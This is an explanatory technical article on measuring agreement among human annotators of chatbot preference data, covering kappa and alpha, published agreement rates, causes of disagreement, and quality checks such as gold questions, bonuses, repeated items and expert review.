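Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, including the common case where each person labels only some of the items:

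$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The disagreement between two labels is 0 or 1 for a two-way choice, and can be the squared difference for scores. In the example above, $D_o$ is 0.27 and $D_e$ is 0.5, so alpha is also 0.46. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators and alpha when several annotators have each seen only part of the data.

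The result also depends on whether the comparison is with one person or with an average. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot responses, with about five assessments per response. Alpha was 0.320 between a single worker and the mean of the others, and 0.583 between OpenAI's o3 model and the human mean. The model therefore agreed with the average more than a single worker did, but that doesn't necessarily make it a better judge. One person's score includes that person's errors and preferences, and a model could match the average while sharing its mistakes.

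### From agreement to accuracy

If two annotators are both correct with probability $q$ and make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a two-way choice, this gives

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

With $A = 0.73$, the square root is 0.68 and $q$ is 0.84, so 73% agreement implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time, for a flip rate of 16%. With balanced labels, kappa equals $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Its inverse is the factor from the previous section by which random flips multiply the number of labels needed. With a kappa of 0.46, settling a close comparison therefore takes about 2.2 times as many labels.

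The calculation is handy, but quite different situations lead to the same 73%.

| How 73% agreement could arise | Accuracy of the annotators |
|---|---|
| Equal accuracy and independent mistakes | 84% each |
| One annotator is always right | 100% and 73% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious, and everyone guesses on the rest | 73% each |
| The same trick fools both annotators on 20% of pairs, and other mistakes are independent | 63% each |
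| Both independently tend to pick the worse response | 16% each |
| Nobody errs, but 84% of people prefer one response and 16% the other in every pair | No correct answer exists |

Shared mistakes are the most worrying case for a developer, because annotators who all favour length, or who all paste the question into the same chatbot, will agree closely. The formula is also too optimistic when items differ in difficulty, because annotators tend to make mistakes on the same hard items. In the last row, the 16% is a minority opinion, so there is no flip rate to estimate.

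### Published agreement rates

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's early work on summarising Reddit posts, measures how often paid labellers agreed with each other and with the researchers. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement among the InstructGPT contractors, and *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) measures it in Anthropic's HH data. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports an agreement figure for crowd workers who gave a single overall preference.

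Two later datasets are useful because several people labelled every pair. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and according to *ResponseRank* (2025), two experts and two ordinary crowd workers labelled each one. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes the other, a set of scored responses from the chipmaker Nvidia. In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual annotations for both datasets and calculated a weighted kappa for each.

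| Dataset | Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Labellers with each other | 72% | 0.44* |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Contractors who labelled training data | 72.6% | 0.45* |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Separate contractors, used for testing | 77.3% | 0.55* |
| Anthropic HH, 2022 | Researchers with crowd workers | about 63% | 0.26* |
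| Safe RLHF, 2023 | Crowd workers, one overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23* |
| MultiPref, 2024 | Four annotators per pair | – | 0.27, weighted |
| HelpSteer2, 2024 | Three to five annotators per pair, none removed | – | 0.39, weighted |

*Calculated from the raw agreement, assuming balanced labels.

In OpenAI's summarisation data, labellers agreed with researchers 72% of the time on items that several people had labelled, and the majority vote of three labellers agreed with them 77% of the time. If everyone, including the researchers, were 83% accurate and erred independently, a single label would match a researcher's 72% of the time and a majority vote 78% of the time. If some pairs were obvious and the rest pure guesswork, a majority vote would match no more often than a single label. The observed 77% is close to the 78% expected from independent errors, so independent variation seems a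 fair description of these labels. However, the calculation would be the same if the labellers differed independently in taste rather than making mistakes.

OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, which were between two samples from the same model, and about 80% of the time on the easiest. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement reached about 95%. This suggests that many of their initial disagreements were oversights or differences in how they read the criteria. But colleagues who have written the instructions together may settle their differences more easily than strangers would, and people also give way in discussions without being persuaded.

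Anthropic's low agreement figure of 63% partly reflects how it collected labels. The company chose crowd workers by spot-checking their writing, not their labels, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. It hoped that variety and numbers would work as well as careful filtering. Workers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which the researchers call some of the easiest lies to catch. The figure also comes from only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspect were unusually hard. Surprisingly, the unscreened InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other more than those who had passed a screening test, so screening people for good judgement evidently need not increase agreement.

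Data cleaning can make published agreement figures look much better. In *HelpSteer2*, the weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included removing annotators who consistently disagreed with others. It reached 0.791 after the researchers kept only the three annotations per item, of up to five, that agreed best. Choosing labels for their agreement necessarily raises agreement. If five people each toss a coin to choose between A and B, at least three of them must match, so keeping the best three would give perfect agreement on meaningless labels. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale but still present. Zhang and colleagues calculated a figure of 0.39 from all the annotations, which is probably a better guide to how much people disagreed, though it is not strictly comparable because they used differences between scores.

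A developer could also raise agreement by choosing easier pairs. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns against making agreement the goal, because comparisons that everyone finds obvious may teach a model only superficial things.

### Asking the same people a different question

Some disagreement comes from how the question is asked. *Safe RLHF* reports that agreement among crowd workers rose from 61.7% with a single overall question to 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety when they judged the two separately. A single question leaves each worker to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness, and two workers who see the same merits in both responses can weigh them differently.

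Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper, tested the effect of format more directly. They used 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and recruited 33 people through a graduate computer science course. Each person labelled the same items in two formats, at different times and in a different order. In one format they rated single responses from 1 to 5, and in the other they saw both responses, chose A, B or neither, and said how large the difference was. Two people labelled each item, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

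Agreement was similar whether annotators rated responses singly or compared them. Weighted kappa was 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for the combined choice and strength of preference. Converting the ratings into preferences gave a kappa of 0.38, against 0.40 for preferences stated directly. These results count against the common belief that people find comparing easier than scoring.

Annotators disagreed on mostly different items in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if two annotators' labels were at least 3 points apart, and the overlap between the two sets of ambiguous items was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous in every format, and that disagreement depends more on task design than on the items.

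That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence supports. Random overlap alone would be between 0.1 and 0.2. With only two annotators per item, whether a hard item produces a large gap is also partly luck, so many hard items would show up in only one format even if the format made no difference. The study did not have people repeat the same format, which would have separated the effect of format from luck.

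Dsouza and Kovatchev's most useful result may be how often people contradicted themselves. They derived a preference from each person's ratings and compared it with the preference the same person had stated. The two matched exactly only 60% of the time, counting "neither" as an answer. Two different people agreed 54–59% of the time. Outright reversals were rarer, since 88% of the comparisons either matched or included a "neither".

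### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues looked at the content of divided pairs instead. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one preference was strong, which was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. These rates don't show why annotators disagreed, because four annotators who were each 84% accurate and erred independently would split on about half of all pairs.

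To find the causes, the researchers read 100 divided pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of them then sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, allowing several causes per pair. They found these among others:

| Cause of disagreement | Share of divided pairs, MultiPref / HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 38% / 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% / 32% |
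| Vague prompt with several valid readings | 20% / 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% / 22% |
| Technical level | 10% / 10% |
| Errors or made-up content in a response | 14% / 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than three-quarters of disagreements involve things like length, complexity and vague prompts, and that most reflect annotators' individual preferences rather than errors. One prompt, for example, asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one response was 356 words long while the other was 53.

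The categories describe how the responses differ. Those differences make it plausible that reasonable people would disagree, but the researchers had to infer what the annotators were thinking. A person who chooses the 356-word answer may want detail, or may have assumed without reading it that the longer answer was more thorough. Someone who prefers detail should choose it again a month later, but the data contains no repeated judgements to check this. The shares are also imprecise, since 14% of 50 pairs is only seven pairs.

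Ordinary reward models do not recognise divided pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two rewards was a sign of disagreement, using a score on which 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the majority labels in MultiPref scored 0.46, and one trained on all the individual labels scored 0.44. They then trained a model to predict an average reward $\mu$ for each response and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for how much people's opinions of it vary. It treats a pair as divided when

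$$|\mu_A - \mu_B| - \lambda(\sigma_A + \sigma_B)$$

is low, where $\lambda$ is a constant the researchers tuned. This raised the score to 0.62 without making the model any worse at predicting which response people prefer. It is a real improvement, but far too weak to decide reliably which individual labels are honest disagreement.

### Answers without an opinion behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, an ICML paper, that people who average labels and people who want to preserve disagreement both assume, without checking, that an annotator had a preference to record. Survey researchers have long known that this assumption can be false. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave nearly unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative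 or to avoid looking ignorant.

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotations into four categories, running from no information about a person's values to a good deal.

| Category | What happened | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator had no preference but had to answer | Ratings of the same item vary wildly | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The annotator formed a view on the spot from whatever stood out | Ratings change with the wording | Ask the question better and interpret the answer cautiously |
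| Measurement artefact | The annotator misread or misunderstood the task | Ratings make no sense, such as a high score for a broken response | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The answer reflects the annotator's values or tastes | Ratings stay stable across time and wording | Train on it, and preserve disagreement |

A constructed preference still has value. If someone would choose A in 75% of contexts, they have a weak preference for A, and a model can reasonably learn it. The authors are concerned about training that treats such a preference as either a settled view or a random click.

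Their first test used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. They classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

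In one exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them and offered to help. One annotator scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues call the second case a constructed preference, because the answer can seem either balanced or evasive.

The classification depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. They expect no one to have a preference about a greeting, so an unstable rating of a greeting is a non-attitude almost by definition. Careless clicking would produce the same unstable ratings. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among annotators who pass attention checks and varies with the type of content, so carelessness could explain some of the cases but not all of them.

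The 44 cases also don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected them for their large gaps. The paper's broader rates are hard to interpret. For PRISM, the main results list 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 (20%), while a robustness check with the same similarity cut-off lists 24,138 out of 43,933 (55%). The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, which fits the larger count better. None of these percentages measures only self-contradiction, because the searches matched similar prompts whatever the responses, and annotators are supposed to give different scores to different answers. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses.

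PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, provides clearer evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts, with 673 pairs of ratings. In 36% of these, the ratings differed by at least 15 points, but four of the seven prompt pairs differed in ways that should affect the rating, such as the age of a child. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version about suppressing automatic shutdown.

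Whether even these prompts are equivalent is a judgement call. On average, annotators rated the first reactor prompt 15 points more harmful than the second, so the wording affected the group as a whole and not only a few erratic people. For the other two pairs, the averages were almost identical. On the four pairs where one prompt was supposed to be worse, 8% of the paired ratings put the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. These results suggest that a sizeable minority of harm ratings are unstable, which is fewer than the headline rates imply but still a lot of noise for a safety dataset.

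### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

The paper's most striking claim is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis. PluriHarms had too few repeated questions, so the researchers measured how much each person's ratings varied within a topic, such as privacy or self-harm. For annotator $a$ and topic $t$,

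$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within topic } t}{\text{expected variance of as many of } a\text{'s ratings chosen at random}}$$

A ratio well below 1 means the person's ratings are much more similar within one topic than across prompts in general, while a ratio near 1 means the topic makes no difference. Three language models assigned the topics. The researchers kept only assignments on which all three agreed and topics in which the person had rated at least five prompts.

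They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. To see the effect on labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most rated it above 50. Compared with draws from everyone, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and for 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half.

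So who labels the data clearly matters, at least with five people per prompt. But the second count is a reason not to attribute every flip to the removal of bad labels, because almost any change in the pool can change the majority when opinion on a prompt is nearly evenly split. Removing a random half of the annotators would have been a useful comparison, since it would show how many labels flip by chance.

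The measure itself is a bigger problem. Suppose two annotators' ratings each have an overall variance of 900. The first rates five prompts about one topic 90, 95, 100, 95 and 90, which gives a ratio of about 0.02. The second thinks the same prompts range from innocent to dangerous and rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. The second annotator's ratio is 0.89, close to random, though they may have read more carefully. The consistent half could therefore include people who treat whole topics as harmful, which would also help explain why consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. The analysis cannot rule this out because it compares ratings of different prompts, not repeated ratings of the same one.

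Screening by background would not have identified these annotators, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. The annotators also did not fall into distinct good and bad groups, so any cut-off would divide people who are nearly alike. Ghafouri and colleagues explicitly leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by these measures improves a reward model.

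### Noise to remove or values to keep

The permissive ratings may be mistakes. People with no firm view of a prompt may choose ratings near the middle of the scale or miss what makes the prompt dangerous, and averaging in their ratings would make a model's safety training too lax. In that case, removing them brings the labels closer to what a careful person would say. But some people may simply think fewer things are harmful, and removing their ratings leaves a stricter group to decide for everyone. A developer might still want the stricter labels, but should then present them openly as a policy choice, not as quality control.

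Kraus and Kroll suggest using the task to judge whether disagreement is error. If the task is to count how often a name appears in a document, a different answer is an error. If it is to recognise sexist language, people have to draw on their own experience, and their disagreement is part of what the developer wants to learn. Image classification falls in between. They also describe researchers who tried so hard to get agreement on television violence that they produced consistent labels hardly any viewer would have accepted. Their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

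Chatbot feedback rarely fits one type, since a single response can contain a wrong date, a condescending tone and too many bullet points. The type of task also doesn't show whether a particular person meant what they recorded. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that annotators have stable habits. In the study, four people judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained why. A classifier could identify the annotator from a single label and explanation 57% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. With 50 labels and explanations from the same person, it was right 96% of the time. The differences between annotators were therefore not just random noise. But the explanations also reveal writing style, so identifying an annotator doesn't show that their labels were considered opinions.

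Asking the same person twice gives more direct evidence. Suppose annotators have a settled preference on every pair, but sometimes record the opposite at random. Let $S$ be how often people repeat their own label, $A$ how often two people agree, and $T$ how often their settled preferences agree. Then

$$2T-1 = \frac{2A-1}{2S-1}$$

When agreement between people is the familiar 73%, $T$ depends on how often annotators repeat their own labels. If they do so only 73% of the time, $T$ is 100%, and all the disagreement comes from unstable answers. If they always do, $T$ is 73%, and all the disagreement is real. If they do so 85% of the time, $T$ is 83%, so people truly differ on about one pair in six.

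Dsouza and Kovatchev's data allows a rough version of this calculation. Their annotators' kappa was 0.50 with themselves and about 0.39 with each other. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.78, which would mean well over half of the disagreement came from people's own instability. This probably overstates it, because the annotators were also switching formats and would presumably have been more consistent within one. Still, it is a reason to doubt Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreement in preference data reflects settled tastes. Developers can get a better estimate by including repeated items in the annotators' work.

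Repeating items cannot reveal that an annotator consistently misunderstands the question. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of the word "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. All three could give the same answers a month later, so they would look like reliable annotators with different values. If the developer meant "informative", the instructions need rewriting, because neither filtering annotators nor training a separate model for each would fix the misunderstanding. To find it, the developer has to interview annotators about how they understood the question, or check whether groups who otherwise answer alike diverge on particular items.

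## Testing annotators while labels are being collected

Interviews and agreement statistics come after annotators have done much of the work. To find problems sooner, many projects test people before hiring them and keep testing them as they label. The table lists the usual checks in roughly the order projects use them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | People who lack the skill or can't follow the instructions | People who stop trying once they are hired |
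| Training round | Misunderstandings of the task | Carelessness that sets in later |
| Gold questions | Inaccurate or careless work on clear items | Errors on hard items, and annotators who recognise the questions |
| Repeated items | Random or very hurried answers | Mistakes a person makes every time |
| Expert review | Consistent mistakes, such as misread instructions | Moderate carelessness, unless the experts check a great many labels |

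### Qualification tests and training rounds

For InstructGPT, OpenAI recruited candidate annotators through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork, and gave them trial tasks. Candidates flagged text that might upset people and ranked several responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI's researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with the researchers' own labels. The researchers also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts out of 7, and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but the researchers applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

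Requiring 75% agreement is strict for comparisons. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation work, the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time, so a careful candidate with different tastes could easily score below 75%.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes a longer process at Meta, with four tests:

- a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing, with a mark of 90% needed on the first part;
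- a test of alignment with Meta's guidelines on sensitive topics, with 80% agreement needed, plus written examples scoring at least 4 out of 5;
- 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, with more than 26 matches to the team's preferences needed;
- a writing test, in which candidates answered at least six of 18 prompts.

Someone who agrees with the team 85% of the time would pass the 31-question test only about half the time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, reports that it is unclear whether these tests applied to the people who labelled preference pairs, and that Meta's follow-up work contains no related information.

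Shorter tests are cheaper, but their results depend more on luck. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), candidates for comparing chatbot responses had to score more than 80% on ten examples, so they needed at least nine correct answers. A candidate who is 85% accurate on such examples has a 46% chance of failing, while one who is 70% accurate has a 15% chance of passing.

A training round lets the developer correct annotators instead of just rejecting them. Annotators for *D2VBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle everyday value dilemmas, discussed difficult cases and did graded practice, with software comparing their answers. They then had to label 50 items with a kappa of at least 0.75 against expert labels, which for a balanced two-way choice means matching the experts at least 87.5% of the time. This is a sensible way to teach a fixed set of rules, but with value dilemmas it may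 also teach annotators to give the experts' opinions instead of their own.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) takes the opposite approach for Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from 3,603 people in five countries. The researchers told annotators to rely only on their personal opinions, which couldn't be marked right or wrong, so they tested attention instead. Everyone completed ten training tasks, and 9.4% of the tasks in this phase were attention tests, in which only one response had anything to do with the prompt. For example, a request for a science essay might appear with one essay, a recipe, a joke and a message about booking a cruise.

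The researchers removed anyone who failed two of these tests. But at that rate, ten tasks contain about one test on average, so the rule can't have caught many people during training. They also held back each group of 500 annotators until it had passed at least 85% of its tests. That is a fairly loose standard, because a group can reach 85% with a fifth of its members choosing at random among four responses, if everyone else always passes.

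### Gold questions and their error rates

Annotators who know they are taking an exam may try harder than they will during hours of routine labelling. Developers can test them during ordinary work by mixing in gold questions, which are items whose answers the developers already know.

Suppose a developer wants to keep annotators who are 85% accurate and drop those who are 70% accurate. It uses 50 gold questions and sets the pass mark at 39, or 78%, which is about halfway between. With $n$ questions and a pass mark of $m$, an annotator with accuracy $q$ passes with probability

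$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}$$

The better annotator has a 93.7% chance of passing, so the developer wrongly rejects about 6% of such people. The weaker annotator has a 13.9% chance, so about one in seven such people passes. The pass mark throughout the table is 78%, rounded up to a whole question.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Chance of rejecting an 85% accurate annotator | Chance of accepting a 70% accurate annotator | Total labels at which the square-root rule calls for this many |
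|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 17% | 24% | 400 |
| 50 | 39 | 6% | 14% | 2,500 |
| 200 | 156 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 40,000 |

With 20 questions, no pass mark works well. Lowering the mark from 16 to 15 reduces wrongful rejections to 7%, but raises wrongful acceptances to 42%. With 200 questions both errors nearly vanish, but few annotators label enough pairs to justify so many. The last column uses a rule of thumb that sets the number of gold questions at the square root of the number of labels a person provides. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites this rule from earlier research.

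Reusing a small pool of gold questions saves money, but the same paper warns that workers notice the repeats and flag them. Two annotators can also find gold questions quickly by comparing what they were given. If each gets 50 gold questions from a pool of 100, they will have about 25 in common, and if each ordinary question goes to only one annotator, any question both have seen must be gold. They can then answer those carefully and rush the rest.

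### Choosing the questions with a reward model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, offer a simple model that shows why the choice of question matters. An annotator treats each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. A careful annotator picks response A as often as people in general would. When the developer compares the annotator's labels with some other set of labels, the chance of a match is

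$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative the comparison is. On a gold question that every careful person answers the same way, $c$ is 1, so someone who is careful 70% of the time gets 85% right. If careful people split evenly, $c$ is 0, and everyone scores 50% however hard they try.

Gold questions should have answers that hardly anyone would dispute. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them with a reward model. The model scores both responses in every unlabelled pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference in scores into a probability $\hat p$ that people prefer the first response. The developer ranks the pairs by certainty, $2\,|\hat p - \tfrac12|$, and selects the most certain. A score difference of 3 gives a certainty of 0.91, and a difference of 0.2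 gives 0.10. Experts can check the selected pairs before the developer uses them.

The method seems to find clear questions. On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, they looked at the 10% of pairs where the reward model was most confident, and its choice matched the recorded preference in more than 90% of them. The remaining mismatches are a reason to keep the expert check. If the reward model has learned to favour long answers, some of its most confident choices will be wrong, and a developer who trusts them will penalise annotators who labelled those pairs correctly.

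The researchers also argue that gold questions should look like ordinary ones. They tested this on Prolific with 90 people, who each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were gold. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which response to select.

| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both gold answers right | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, at least one wrong | Difference |
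|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The ordinary-looking questions separated people better, as expected, but only by about 4 points. The margin of error on that difference would be more than twice as large even if each group had split evenly between passing and failing. The experiment does show that two questions reveal little about a participant, since those who failed were still right on about four-fifths of the other pairs.

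### Bonuses for passing

A developer can also use gold questions to reward careful work. In the simplest contract, every annotator gets a base payment and those who pass get a bonus. Both Liu papers analyse this as a game in which the developer announces the terms and the annotator then decides how much effort to put in.

With 50 clear questions and a pass mark of 39, an annotator who is careful 40% of the time has a 14% chance of earning the bonus. Being careful 70% of the time raises this to 94%. Going from 70% to 90% adds only 6 percentage points, so the annotator has little reason to make the extra effort. The bonus therefore encourages people to do slightly more than enough to pass. Paying in proportion to the score rewards every improvement equally.

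The theory compares each contract with an ideal one, in which the company could observe effort directly. Liu and colleagues show that with $n$ questions, the company's loss relative to this ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ for a pass-or-fail bonus and $1/n$ for proportional pay. Going from 50 to 200 questions would cut the loss to about 43% of its original size with the bonus, and to 25% with proportional pay. In earlier theory, the loss from a bonus shrank exponentially, but only a few fixed levels of effort were allowed. Real annotators can ease off slightly, which is hard to detect with a test.

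These results describe how fast the loss shrinks, and the paper's simulations, in which proportional pay did better, use assumed values for effort and money. They also assume that annotators dislike uncertain pay. In theory, a single question would be enough for people who care only about the average payment, but relying on one would be unwise in practice. The Prolific experiment doesn't show whether bonuses make people more careful, because it offered everyone the same bonus, worth half the base payment.

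### Repeated items

Gold questions need known answers, which many preference pairs don't have. Repeated items don't need them, because they test whether an annotator gives the same answer twice. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated how offensive tweets were. Each batch of 40 questions included two repeated tweets, two with obvious answers and one attention check.

Liu and colleagues call this approach self-consistency monitoring. They assume that a careful annotator contradicts their own earlier label with probability $\delta/2$, so $c$ becomes $1-\delta$. Their main calculation sets $\delta$ at 0.02, so someone who is always careful would give matching labels on 99% of repeated pairs, against 89% for someone who is careful 80% of the time. With 60 repeated pairs and a limit of two contradictions, a developer would wrongly fail about 2% of annotators who are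 always careful and wrongly pass about 4% of those who are careful 80% of the time.

So few repeats are enough only if $\delta$ is small. The unstable PRISM ratings suggest that people who are paying attention can contradict themselves more than 1% of the time. If careful annotators change their minds on 15% of pairs, the two match rates become 85% and 78%, and telling them apart with 5% error each way takes about 330 repeats. The developer also has to know $\delta$ in advance, because an annotator who is always careful but sometimes changes their mind can have the same match rate as one who guesses on 30% of pairs and is perfectly consistent on the rest.

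An annotator who always picks the response on the left will give consistent labels when shown the same pair twice, unless the developer swaps the order the second time. Swapping doesn't catch annotators who always choose the longer response, so someone else has to review their labels.

### Expert review of a sample

In expert review, a senior annotator or researcher labels some of the same pairs and compares the results. But experts have preferences too. In the model, $c$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)$, where $p$ is the probability that a careful annotator prefers A and $p_e$ is the probability that the expert does.

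If 75% of careful people prefer one response in every pair, and experts split the same way, then $c$ is 0.25. A fully careful annotator matches the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches 60% of the time. Telling these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 4,100 checked labels. If a panel of experts could always identify the majority preference, about 860 would be enough.

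Liu and colleagues estimated how many checked labels per annotator four real datasets would need, under the generous assumption that the checker knows exactly how people in general divide on each pair. Three needed 100 to 500 to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. For someone who labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly review could mean checking several hundred, and a company that can afford that might as well have the experts do the labelling. The estimates for two of the datasets, including Skywork, are rough because they use reward models to approximate how people would divide.

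These figures apply to detecting annotators who occasionally choose at random, where each label carries little information. Experts need far fewer examples to spot a consistent mistake, such as always rewarding invented citations, especially if annotators explain their choices. Community Alignment collected written reasons, which trained auditors rated as high, medium or low quality. During annotator training, a group could move on only when at least 85% of its reasons were rated medium or high. In the main phase, annotators gave reasons for 28% of their choices. All annotators had to write in English so that the auditors could read what they wrote, which excluded people who didn't know English from a dataset meant to represent several cultures.

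### Retraining or removing annotators

One failed test is weak evidence against an annotator. If a developer gives the 50-question test every month, an annotator who is steadily 85% accurate has a 54% chance of failing at least once in a year. Removing people only after two failures in a row is much safer. The chance of failing the first two tests is 0.4% for this annotator and 74% for one who is 70% accurate.

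Retraining annotators makes sense when their errors suggest a misunderstanding. But useful feedback often reveals which questions were gold, so the developer has to replace them. The Community Alignment researchers mainly gave annotators extra guidance, but they also removed more than 350 people for reasons that included repeated low-quality explanations, copied and pasted feedback, and suspected use of AI.

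Projects also differ in how much of a person's work they discard. The tweet project dropped any batch with at least two wrong answers among its five checks, which removed 12% of the data. This preserves the rest of a person's work if they only had a bad day, but five checks give a rough measure of accuracy. Someone who gets each check right 90% of the time would lose 8% of their batches by chance. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which collected judgements about AI agents leaking private information, is stricter. A language model flags weak explanations, researchers review the annotators with many of them, and anyone they confirm as low-quality loses all their labels. That is reasonable if the person was careless throughout, but it wastes good labels if they worked carefully for a month before losing interest.

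### Annotators who use AI

An annotator who pastes every pair into a chatbot could pass nearly all of these checks. Clear gold questions are easy for chatbots, and a developer who chooses them with a reward model selects the pairs on which an AI system is most confident. Chatbots also tend to give the same answer when a clear pair is repeated. Expert review may not help, because a model can agree with the average person more than another person does, as o3 did in *HumanAgencyBench*.

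Reviewers can examine the written reasons annotators are asked to give, but AI-text detectors are a poor way to do it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that detectors do much worse on paraphrased text and on kinds of text they weren't built for. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to classify. Even a fairly good detector would wrongly flag many people. If 100 of 1,000 annotators use AI, and a detector flags 80% of them and 10% of everyone else, it will flag 170 people, 90 of whom didn't use AI. Running it again on more of their writing might not clear them, because someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's may be flagged every time.

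Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers. Of those 100, 44 had seen AI-generated responses, and only five of the 44 had used automated detectors. The most common signs were an AI-like style and unusually fast completion, each mentioned by 28 people. Speed is the more useful sign, since very fast work is probably careless even if no AI was involved. The document for OpenAI's reviewers that Cox obtained instructs them to judge the overall pattern and not to reveal what made them suspicious.

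A language model that grades explanations, like the one in *PrivacyAlign*, could make things worse because it rewards specific reasons, which chatbots are good at producing. A lazy annotator with a chatbot might score better than an honest one who writes "B is clearer". *PrivacyAlign* sensibly shows annotators an AI-written comparison of the two responses only after they have recorded their own choice and reasons, which they may then revise. This should keep the comparison from shaping their first judgement, though it can't stop them from opening a chatbot in another window.

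Developers could also add gold questions that popular chatbots get wrong and most people get right. An annotator who keeps giving the chatbot's wrong answer would stand out, even without any writing to examine. Such questions are getting harder to find as models improve, and each new model may make some of them useless. Of the 44 researchers who had seen AI-generated responses, nine said that workers had volunteered that they used AI. Workers are presumably less likely to admit this if they would lose pay for it.

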